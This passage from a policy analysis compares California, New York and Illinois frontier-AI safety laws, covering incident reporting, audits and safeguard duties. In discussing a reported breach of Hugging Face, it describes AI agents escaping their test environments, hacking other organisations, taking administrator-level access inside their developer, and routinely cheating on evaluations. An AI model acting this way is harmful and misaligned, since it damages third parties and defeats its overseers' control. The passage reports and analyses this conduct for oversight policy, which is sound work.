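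It is unclear whether SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that it would have required companies to take more measures against such losses of control. Its duty to take reasonable care began before training, so it would have covered models in testing. But its ban on using a model that posed an unreasonable risk exempted "reasonable evaluation". The Attorney General could have argued that testing hacking agents in an environment they could escape was not reasonable. The first audit might not have helped, because the bill did not require developers to finish it by July.

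### A narrow definition or a wide one

A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the narrow scope, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". METR had found earlier in the year that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tests. If a broader rule required a report for each attempt, officials would have to look for the few serious incidents among thousands of trivial ones.

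That is a good reason to exclude ordinary cheating, but not escapes and attacks on other companies, which are much rarer. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Even if all of these happened in one year, reporting each one to the state would have required fewer than two short reports a week.

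Companies also worry about confidentiality, since a report on a break-in may describe flaws that other attackers could use. SB 53 already exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, but it lets the office share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies after considering the risks to security and trade secrets. More detailed reports would also make the office a more attractive target for hackers.

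Writing a report costs little, but a wider duty to report could discourage companies from looking for problems, as the reports required under Executive Order 14110 might have done. Arnold and Llerena suggest setting minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that companies cannot avoid reporting by doing fewer assessments, and letting companies combine and anonymise some reports. They would accept periodic reports for less urgent events, or a simple notice followed by details once the company has dealt with the problem.

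Arnold and Llerena argue for a wider definition mainly because the current one mostly covers events the government would hear about anyway, such as an AI system contributing to dozens of deaths. The current definition also requires a developer to know whether its model was deceptive and what this implies about future risk, even though finding that out is a large part of why the state wants reports. They would require reports of stolen weights and loss of control even if these caused no harm, and of unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or security failures.

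SB 53 did not cover several other incidents either. Mission Local reports that OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. If that activity had been reportable, OpenAI would have had to tell the state within 15 days, by the middle of June, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Reuters later connected OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website, also in May. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their systems had gained unauthorised access to other organisations.

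In each case, outsiders depended on what the company or the victim chose to disclose, or on journalists. OpenAI let METR and Redwood investigate, but limited them to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July. The two groups agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards had been or how well it had responded. A state report would not have filled these gaps, because SB 53 requires so little detail. Arnold and Llerena therefore also want agencies to have the power to investigate and to make rules about what reports contain.

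Newsom's spokesperson replied to critics that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the annual review it requires covers only which models and developers the law should apply to. The Office of Emergency Services can accept an equivalent federal reporting scheme in place of the state's, but only the legislature can widen the definition of an incident.

### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

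On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes OpenAI as the first major AI company to call for changes to the law. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it.

The company wanted developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. These safeguard duties would go further than a wider duty to report. They would also apply at the stage when the breach happened, long before a model's release triggers SB 53's public report.

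However, OpenAI defined a serious incident narrowly. The Next Web reports that the definition covered conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The Hugging Face breach fits this almost exactly. The definition might not cover an agent that defaced a website or shut down a hospital's computers without reading anything confidential. It also would not cover an agent that attacked only its own developer, although California's complaint alleges that OpenAI's agents had also gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company.

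OpenAI's motives drew some suspicion. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, as warning that the new duties could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he accepted that such protections might be necessary. OpenAI reported that its new safeguards had required "substantial engineering work" and delayed its research. Kimura's concern about small companies is a reason to apply the monitoring duty only to large frontier developers, as SB 53 already does with safety frameworks.

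Calvin welcomed the request because the idea that a model could be dangerous before its release was still new to policymakers. But the request came in the final days of the legislative session, and it was unclear whether lawmakers had time to act on it.

### California's lawsuit

State attorneys general turned to older laws on consumer protection and data privacy. Fifteen states demanded answers from OpenAI about the breach, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office). They wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company might have broken those laws (quoted in City & State PA, 2026).

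In early September, California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened his own investigation. He already had a binding agreement with OpenAI from its 2025 corporate restructuring, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays Politico's reporting. The agreement required security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety of each model.

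Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. The title page of the complaint cites two state laws, but not SB 53. The first is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The second is a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance, which includes conduct that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or property of a whole community. SB 53 leaves such laws in place because its duties add to those under other laws.

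The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict controls and constant monitoring, and failed to follow its internal policies. The last allegation resembles a breach of SB 53's duty to follow a safety framework. But under the Unfair Competition Law, the state may not need to prove that those policies were part of the framework SB 53 requires.

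Bonta wants a court order to change OpenAI's practices. He also wants the company to give up profits from the alleged conduct, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The civil penalties are up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the total would be only $400,000. It could be much higher if the court counted misleading statements separately for each customer. Still, the order would probably matter more to OpenAI than the fines.

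Whether that order amounts to a safeguard duty depends on which claims succeed. If the state wins only on deception, OpenAI could comply by describing its testing accurately, much as it could under a transparency duty. The nuisance claim goes further because a court would have to decide whether OpenAI's precautions were reasonable, and could then order better ones. Bonta describes the law as simple: "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). SB 1047 would have written a similar rule into statute for the largest models.

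A nuisance case is a slower and less certain way to get there. SB 1047 would have told every covered developer in advance what it had to do, whereas Bonta has to persuade a judge to apply a general law to a new technology after the event. An order would bind only OpenAI, although other developers would probably take note of it.

OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports. If its competitors tested similar models behind similar barriers, OpenAI could use that to argue that its precautions were reasonable, as it could have under SB 1047. The comparison would help less if OpenAI had seen warning signs and continued testing. The state says it still lacks much of the evidence on this point. It alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas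 with mostly public information and redacted summaries of selected incidents, and refused to provide details of all the incidents OpenAI knew about.

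## From safeguard duty to transparency duty: New York's RAISE Act

On 12 June 2025, less than nine months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which included a similar ban on releasing dangerous models. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, but only after lawmakers had agreed to replace it with a text based on SB 53. She signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

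### The bill passed in June 2025

The New York State Senate's original *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered developers that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train such models. A model counted as a frontier model if it passed SB 1047's computing and cost thresholds, or if its developer had used a frontier model to train it, a technique called distillation, at a computing cost above $5 million. A company that spent $150 million on its best model and $6 million on distilling it into a cheaper one would have had the same duties for both.

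Before deploying a model, the developer had to implement a safety framework, publish it with redactions, and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It also had to put "appropriate safeguards" in place to prevent an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A separate clause barred it from deploying a model if doing so would create such a risk. As in SB 1047, these rules also applied to most internal uses.

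Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that committed a crime without meaningful human intervention. The Attorney General could seek an injunction and a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for a later one. These penalties did not depend on harm or an imminent threat, unlike the main penalty in SB 1047.

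The ban was narrower than it looked, however, because harm caused by another person counted only if three things were true: the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities, and better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. A developer whose model might help a terrorist make a pathogen could have argued that such an attack was possible but not probable. Yet a New York State Senate page making the case for the bill cited this danger, quoting OpenAI's finding that its latest model was "on the cusp" of helping novices reproduce a known biological threat.

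### Why Hochul found it too unspecific

Hochul wrote in her signing memorandum that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*). This was a reasonable criticism of the safeguard duties, because the bill did not define an unreasonable risk or an appropriate safeguard. SB 1047 had at least listed considerations for judging reasonable care and planned for state guidance. New York's bill did neither, so developers would have had even less idea in advance of what a court would expect.

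The libertarian Reason Foundation made a related objection in *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*, arguing that the bill gave the Attorney General extraordinary discretion to decide what counted as an unreasonable risk. That overstates the power, because the Attorney General could only sue, and a judge would have decided the case. But a company facing a possible $10 million penalty and an injunction might well have followed the Attorney General's view without waiting for a judge.

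Lawmakers removed the duty, though they could have made it more specific by borrowing SB 1047's four considerations or by letting an agency define the terms. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces the memorandum's list of agreed changes: safety frameworks with "standardized criteria", incident reports within 72 hours, allowances for reports on models that outsiders had modified, and a new state office. The list does not mention the release ban. SB 53 contains no such ban, and according to the New York politics magazine City & State (2025), Hochul had opened negotiations with a proposal almost identical to that law.

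### How the law changed after it was signed

New York governors can sign an act on the condition that the legislature later amends it through an agreed bill, called a chapter amendment. The law firm Davis Polk describes the amendments as a condition of Hochul's approval. In December she signed the June text, which still had its release ban and $10 million penalty. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* noted at the time that the agreed revisions were not yet part of the enacted law. Another firm, Alston & Bird, reported the new revenue threshold and effective date before the final text was available.

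The amendment was introduced on 6 January 2026 and passed the second chamber on 11 March, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026). It repealed and replaced the whole article that the June bill had created. The final column below follows the text of the amendment from the New York State Legislature.

| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Terms agreed in December 2025 | Amendment signed in March 2026 |
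|---|---|---|---|
| Covered developers | Those that had spent over $100 million on training frontier models | Large developers, with annual revenue above $500 million | All frontier developers, with the heaviest duties for those with revenue above $500 million |
| Ban on releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | Not among the listed terms | None |
| Safety framework | Had to describe reasonable protections and detailed testing procedures | Had to meet "standardized criteria" | Must describe "in detail" how the developer handles ten topics, and the developer must follow it |
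| Maximum penalties | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million, plus $1,000 a day for failing to register |
| Regulator | Attorney General, with documents also going to the state's homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General brings lawsuits | The same |
| Effective date | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

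On a literal reading, the release ban took effect on 19 March 2026, ninety days after 19 December 2025, and was New York law for eight days until Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March. This probably had little practical effect, since both houses had already passed the replacement.

The new definition of a large developer also changed which companies the law covers. The June bill would have applied all its duties to a laboratory that had spent $2 billion on training but had almost no revenue. Under the final law, as under SB 53, such a laboratory does not need a safety framework and is not subject to the main penalty clause. The final law also drops the separate test for distilled models, so a distilled model counts only if its own training passes 10^26 operations.

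### What New York added to California's model

Most of the final act repeats SB 53, including the definition of catastrophic risk, the reports on new models, and the ban on false statements. But New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic in its framework, while California requires it only to describe how it "approaches" the topic. New York's wording restores some of the detail that California's legislature removed from SB 53 in September 2025. The difference could matter a great deal, because it gives the Attorney General a better argument that a vague framework breaks the law.

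New York also has higher penalties for repeated violations than California. A company that broke the law three times could face up to $7 million in penalties in New York, compared with $3 million in California. The June bill would have allowed up to $70 million. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, Hochul reportedly wanted a flat maximum of $1 million.

The act's largest addition is a regulator, a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which already oversees cybersecurity rules for banks, insurers and other financial companies. The office receives incident reports and summaries of developers' assessments of the risks from using their models internally. Developers need the office's agreement to send those summaries less often than every three months, whereas in California they can choose another reasonable schedule themselves. From 2028, the office must also publish an annual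 report in which it can recommend changes to the law.

Large frontier developers must register with the office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. Each developer's disclosure statement lists its name, offices and contacts, and the developer must renew it every two years or whenever the information materially changes. Privately held companies must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of the company or did so in the previous five years. Companies traded on a stock exchange only have to list owners of 50% or more, and few large companies have an owner with that much.

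The registration requirement is technically a ban on releasing models, but it is very different from the one lawmakers removed. The office checks the paperwork and the payment, and the act gives it no power to refuse registration because a model is dangerous. After a hearing, it can fine an unregistered company $1,000 a day. A full year of fines would total $365,000, or about 0.07% of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue.

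Registered companies also pay for the office through "pro rata shares" of its costs, though the act does not specify whether the shares depend on revenue, the number of models or something else. These fees could make it easier for the office to hire people who understand frontier models, since it would not have to compete with schools and hospitals for state money.

New York's law is weaker than California's in that it has no whistleblower protections of its own. A March 2025 draft of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* included provisions on audit reports and a section on employees' rights, but the legislature dropped both before passing the bill in June. The Attorney General's office does run a portal where technology workers can report dangerous or potentially illegal AI development.

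### Could the office bring back safeguard duties?

New York's office has much more room to act than any California agency under SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's authority to make and enforce rules as broad. That authority is broad for rules about information, but the office has much less power over what developers do to make their models safe.

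The act authorises rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". The office also "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if they would facilitate safety and transparency. The act's examples are information after a critical safety incident, "sharing plans and protocols", and sending frameworks to the office. This provision probably lets the office impose such requirements, because an agency does not need a statute's permission to think about a rule, though a company might argue that "consider" does not mean "impose".

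Such disclosure rules could make a company's duty to follow its framework stricter. The office could define "in detail" to mean that a framework must name every test, give the score that counts as a warning, and explain what the company does when a model reaches it. Alder, the hypothetical company that tests for biological danger with a multiple-choice quiz, would then have to publish its warning score in advance. If a model scored very high, Alder could no longer decide that the threshold had not been reached, unless it openly changed its framework or broke it.

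But the office probably could not order Alder to replace its quiz with a laboratory trial. The act requires developers to describe their tests and precautions but does not require any particular test or precaution, and the office's extra power covers only "reporting or publication". A court would also see that the legislature had enacted a duty to take appropriate safeguards and then repealed it. The replacement mentions developers "taking due care" only in its opening findings, as California's law does.

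As a middle ground, a rule could require every company to state in its framework whether it runs trials with human participants and, if not, why. Alder could still answer that it runs none because they cost too much, but that answer would be public.

Rules could fill two other gaps in SB 53. The office could require companies to submit their full frameworks, including passages redacted from the public versions. The June bill would have given state officials nearly complete access on request, but the final act, like SB 53, only requires companies to keep the unredacted text. The office might also be able to require reports on events like the Hugging Face breach, even if they do not meet the statutory definition of a critical safety incident. It could argue that these reports count as "additional reporting," but a company could reply that the legislature had already decided which incidents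 it must report.

The same limits affect Hochul's suggestion in September 2026 that the state could investigate safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office could probably require a developer to disclose whether it can shut down its models. Requiring developers to build that ability would be a safeguard duty like the one in SB 1047, and would most likely need a new statute.

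### Preparations for January 2027

In January 2026, Hochul proposed a body to enforce a range of state AI rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount* (2026). The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT, now administers the RAISE Act. It did not announce its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, until 21 September. Gilman is a technology lawyer who had led compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake.

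DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large frontier developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), a critical blog post, points out that neither the law nor the state's announcement names the companies it covers. Each company must therefore work out for itself whether the law covers it, though DIGIT will publish a list of the companies that register.

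DIGIT does not appear to have proposed any regulation under the act by late November. Unless that changes, when the law takes effect, companies will have only the statute's text to determine what "in detail" means. Those that already have a framework for California may then submit much the same document in New York and wait for any objections.

The state has also started to build the expertise it would need to object. On 10 November, Hochul announced a centre that will independently test frontier AI systems, conduct research and train safety experts (Spangler, 2026, *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*). *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, adds that the centre will be at Binghamton University and will help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. The centre's researchers could tell DIGIT that Alder's quiz is a poor test,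 but DIGIT would still need a legal basis to do anything about it. The act does not expressly require companies to give the centre access to unreleased models.

A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the state's AI laws, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that the unit will also investigate potential harms and help develop policy. James will need DIGIT's cooperation because companies send their confidential reports to DIGIT, which must consider sharing them with her but doesn't have to do so.

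Other states might benefit from these reports too. Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states exchange them through an existing platform for financial regulators. The act already lets DIGIT share reports with other government bodies, and a secure system would partly address concerns about leaks.

### Did the sponsors give away too much?

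The sponsors' supporters can point to the measures beyond California's law that legislators restored after Hochul proposed that law's exact wording, as reported in Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), which carries the City & State article. Gounardes also defended disclosure in the replacement bill he introduced, published by the New York State Senate (2026). Its findings state that major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them provide consistent and sufficient information. On this view, a mandatory, standardised framework is a real improvement even without a release ban. Gounardes and Bores later stood beside Hochul when she introduced Gilman.

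The compromise also had the advantage of becoming law, unlike SB 1047. Hochul made the amendments a condition of her approval, so she might have vetoed the bill without them.

Industry groups liked the compromise for a different reason, its alignment with California. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents technology companies in New York, welcomed the alignment because it reduced the number of conflicting state rules. The final law also addresses the law firm Burgher Gray's concern, in *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), that the December text could disproportionately burden early-stage companies. That concern was somewhat exaggerated, since a start-up that spent $6 million on a distilled model was a large developer only if its total spending on frontier models exceeded $100 million.

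Critics reply that the changes removed the most important part of the bill. Berman and Oberfield write that the amendments "dampened considerably" its reach, and the headline "watered down" is blunter. The critics are right about the safeguard duties, which the amendments removed completely. But they may underestimate the office, which could make New York's disclosure rules much stricter than California's if it uses its powers.

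An October 2026 New York City Council hearing showed that stricter disclosure would still leave companies to decide whether to release a model that failed an independent safety test. According to 張, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta could not promise to automatically hold back such a model. Under the June bill, the Attorney General could have used the failure as evidence that releasing the model was illegal. Under the final law, the company may release it unless its own framework forbids that. If the test was part of its framework, the company must publish a summary of the result.

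## Independent audits and the return of safeguard duties in 2026

Under the California and New York laws, a developer writes its own safety framework, and the state relies mostly on the developer's account of whether it followed that framework. An independent audit would give the state a second account. Illinois became the first state to require one when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. In November, two years after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, his advisers recommended that California go much further by setting binding safety standards and giving the state power to shut down dangerous models.

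### What an audit duty has to settle

A law that requires audits has to settle:

- who may act as auditor, who picks the auditor and who pays;
- the standard against which the auditor checks the developer;
- which documents, staff and models the developer must open to the auditor;
- who receives the report, and how much of it the public can read.

The result of an audit depends most on the standard the auditor applies. Of the two hypothetical developers in the discussion of SB 53, Alder kept its weak promise to run a quiz on biological weapons, while Birch broke its promise to run a four-month laboratory trial. An auditor checking compliance compares each company's conduct with its own framework, and would find nothing wrong at Alder and a serious deviation at Birch. If the audit covers adequacy, the auditor has to judge whether a quiz can show that a model is safe to release, and Alder would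 probably get the worse result.

In either case, the auditor's opinion isn't binding unless the statute attaches a consequence to it, such as a penalty or a delayed release. An auditor can check compliance largely from test logs and records of release decisions, but will often also need access to the model to test it when judging adequacy.

### Audit clauses that California and New York dropped

SB 1047 would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year to assess their compliance with the bill. Because the bill included a duty of reasonable care, auditors would almost certainly have had to consider whether a developer's safeguards were adequate. A state board would have set auditing standards, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)*, a July 2025 staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

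That analysis also proposed an audit clause for SB 53, and Senator Wiener accepted it. From 2030, a large developer would have had to hire an auditor every year to report on whether it had substantially complied with its own framework, and to give the auditor any material reasonably necessary for the audit. The Attorney General would have received only a high-level summary, which would have been exempt from the public records law. The Attorney General could also have sought up to $10,000 from an auditor who broke the rules.

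The draft also required the auditor to report any passage in the framework that was too unclear to determine whether the developer had complied. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI conceded that its framework was ambiguous, but only after a watchdog had accused it of breaking the law. An auditor might have found the ambiguity earlier, and OpenAI could have fixed it before releasing the model.

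The committee's staff compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. They chose a 2030 start date to give the auditing industry four years to grow. But the audit requirement was gone by September, after Wiener amended the bill to address opponents' concerns (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).

In July, the staff had called audits arguably the most significant difference between SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. They appear to have relied on an early version of the RAISE Act, because New York's legislature removed the audit provisions before passing the bill in June.

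### What Illinois requires

The Illinois act follows SB 53 closely. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large frontier developers do not have to publish and follow a framework, or hire an auditor, until 1 January 2028. If a company becomes a large developer after that, the audit duty applies 90 days later. For example, a start-up whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2028 becomes a large developer on 1 January 2029 and needs an auditor from 1 April.

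The developer chooses the auditor. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a guide from the law firm Skadden, explain that the auditor must be an independent third party with demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis of a California bill on auditors, lists what the report must contain:

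- whether the developer has substantially complied with the act;
- any material deviations, with an explanation and, where applicable, advice on how to comply better;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the company has appointed senior staff to run them and given those staff real authority;
- the people who did the audit, their conflicts of interest and how they managed them;
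- the methods and the information they used;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send the report to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. It must keep the report for as long as the model exists and for five years afterward.

A company that fails to get an audit faces the same maximum penalties as under New York's law, $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. A critical audit report does not appear to carry its own penalty, but it would give the Attorney General a signed account of possible violations. California's Attorney General, by contrast, has to find them through tips, press reports or subpoenas.

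The Illinois audit is broader than the one California dropped because it covers the developer's compliance with the whole act, including the duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and not only with its framework. If a company decides that an incident does not meet the legal definition, an auditor can later disagree in writing. The act's list of what an audit report must contain does not include California's requirement to point out unclear passages in the framework.

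Useful audits may also take some time to appear. The duties to follow a framework and to hire an auditor start on the same day, so an auditor in early 2028 would have almost no record to examine. A company that waits until the end of 2028 might publish its first report in January 2029.

The Illinois House passed the bill unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. An OpenAI representative told senators in April that the federal government was well placed to lead on frontier safety, but that Illinois, California and New York could also lead if their laws were aligned.

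Illinois requires audits, but California and New York do not, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm adds that Illinois will let a developer comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard, but only if that standard includes audits at least as rigorous as the state's own.

### Compliance or adequacy

Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the Illinois bill, accepts that the bill covers only compliance. A company could follow its framework perfectly and have an auditor confirm it, he told Dougherty, "and yet it's still a risky thing to have out in the world". He called the law a huge step forward, and next he wants outside evaluators to judge whether models are ready for release.

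Anthropic has moved in the same direction. In 2024 it expected the law to eventually require outside testing, but thought it was not yet clear what kind would work. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to aeroplanes and called for mandatory outside tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. He wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

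The company's accompanying proposal describes an adequacy audit, in which an evaluator would see the developer's unredacted risk report, work with its most capable models and question the developer about its safeguards. The evaluator would then publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the developer's view of the risk. At Alder, such an evaluator could write that the quiz proves very little, a question that an auditor in Illinois has no duty to consider.

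The same month, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a federal discussion draft that would require both kinds of audit. Twice a year, a licensed verifier would check the developer's compliance and assess whether its framework and its response to the risks it had detected were adequate.

| | What the auditor checks | First audit | Who sees the result | Outcome |
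|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Compliance with the bill, including reasonable care | 2026 | Public and Attorney General, with redactions; Attorney General in full on request | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Compliance with the framework, and the framework's clarity | 2030 | Attorney General, in summary | Clause dropped |
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with the act, and internal controls | 2028 | State officials; public, with redactions | Enacted |
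| Federal discussion draft | Compliance with the act, and adequacy of the framework and precautions | After enactment | A federal centre for AI standards | Draft |

### Auditors, costs and conflicts of interest

TechNet, which represents technology executives, told Illinois legislators that the bill would make private companies decide "highly subjective" questions without national standards or certification. The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology groups had made a similar complaint about a 2025 bill on auditors, calling the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent". They wanted certified auditors who faced legal consequences for misconduct.

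The objection is more serious for adequacy audits than for the compliance audit Illinois adopted. Checking whether Birch completed its four-month trial takes little subjective judgment, but whether a two-month trial was enough is a difficult scientific question on which outside experts may disagree as much as the company's own staff do. Even a compliance audit needs some judgment, because the Illinois test is whether the developer "substantially" complied, and a vague framework gives the auditor little to measure. Under the act, auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards, but those standards were not written for dangerous-capability tests.

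Supporters reply that auditing will not mature as a profession until companies are required to hire auditors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argued in 2025 that governments can create a market that serves the public when companies would not create it themselves. Illinois allowed almost 18 months between the signing of its law and the first audits, while California's draft allowed four years. The Illinois schedule probably leaves enough time to train people to check records, but not to settle how to test a model for biological risk.

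The cost to developers is a weaker objection, since the duty applies only above $500 million in annual revenue. Even for the smallest company covered, a $5 million audit would cost about 1% of revenue. Regulating the auditors also costs the state money. California's Government Operations Agency estimated that it would spend $5 million to $10 million a year registering them under the 2025 version of AB 1405, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

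Conflicts of interest are harder to deal with. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, describes auditors who evaluate AI systems on behalf of the companies that make them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies will work with them again. An auditor has only a few possible clients, so it could lose much of its income by upsetting one.

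Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but those auditors must follow detailed standards and can lose their professional licences, which makes it harder to bend the rules to please a client. Illinois relies mainly on disclosure of conflicts of interest. Anthropic suggested that the government or a pooled fund could pay evaluators, so that none would depend on a single developer.

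### California regulates the auditors first

California has tried to establish AI auditing as a profession before requiring anyone to use auditors. On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, and AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan.

The early, much more ambitious version of SB 813, on CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had the Attorney General choose private organisations to certify AI models. If a certified model then injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. A later version replaced this with a seven-member state commission that would write safety standards for auditors to apply. CalChamber objected that no seven people could know enough about every use of AI, from healthcare to cybersecurity.

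The enacted law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), tells the Government Operations Agency, rather than a new commission, to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. These auditors may charge the companies they assess market rates, but may not accept a fee that depends on the result. If a model causes harm and the victim sues, the fact that the developer had an audit is relevant but does not decide the case.

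The law expressly does not require any developer to hire one of these organisations. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the framework voluntary. The lack of a requirement may explain why the Senate approved the final version by 37 votes to 0.

AB 1405 imposes its duties on auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public registry by 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of compliance with California's AI laws. The public can report misconduct, and the responsible agency can remove an auditor from the registry or refer the case to the Attorney General. During an audit, auditors may not seek or accept a job with the company being audited. Earlier drafts also barred such jobs for 12 months afterwards.

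### Executive Order N-9-26

Nine days after signing the two bills, Newsom ordered his administration to carry them out faster. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites AI agents that had hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months, and apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI. It moves the deadline for the verification criteria from January 2028 to May 2027 and the registry deadline from January 2029 to December 2027, a month before Illinois starts to require audits.

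The order also gave the Government Operations Agency about two months to recommend changes to the law. The agency had to consider whether California should:

- make large frontier developers place verification organisations on site, to carry out periodic audits and evaluations;
- require independent verification of safety frameworks, model reports and risk assessments;
- require a "kill switch" for frontier models, which a verification organisation would test on an ongoing basis;
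- widen the definition of a critical safety incident to include a range of events in which developers lose control of a model.

Annual audits find mistakes long after a company makes them. An on-site verifier could see a poorly contained test while it was still running, and might have questioned the one that led to the Hugging Face breach. But verifiers who work beside a company's staff every day may come to share the staff's assumptions. Johnson reports that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September calling for standards for independent evaluators. The order included a question about on-site verifiers but did not require any company to admit them.

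### The November recommendations

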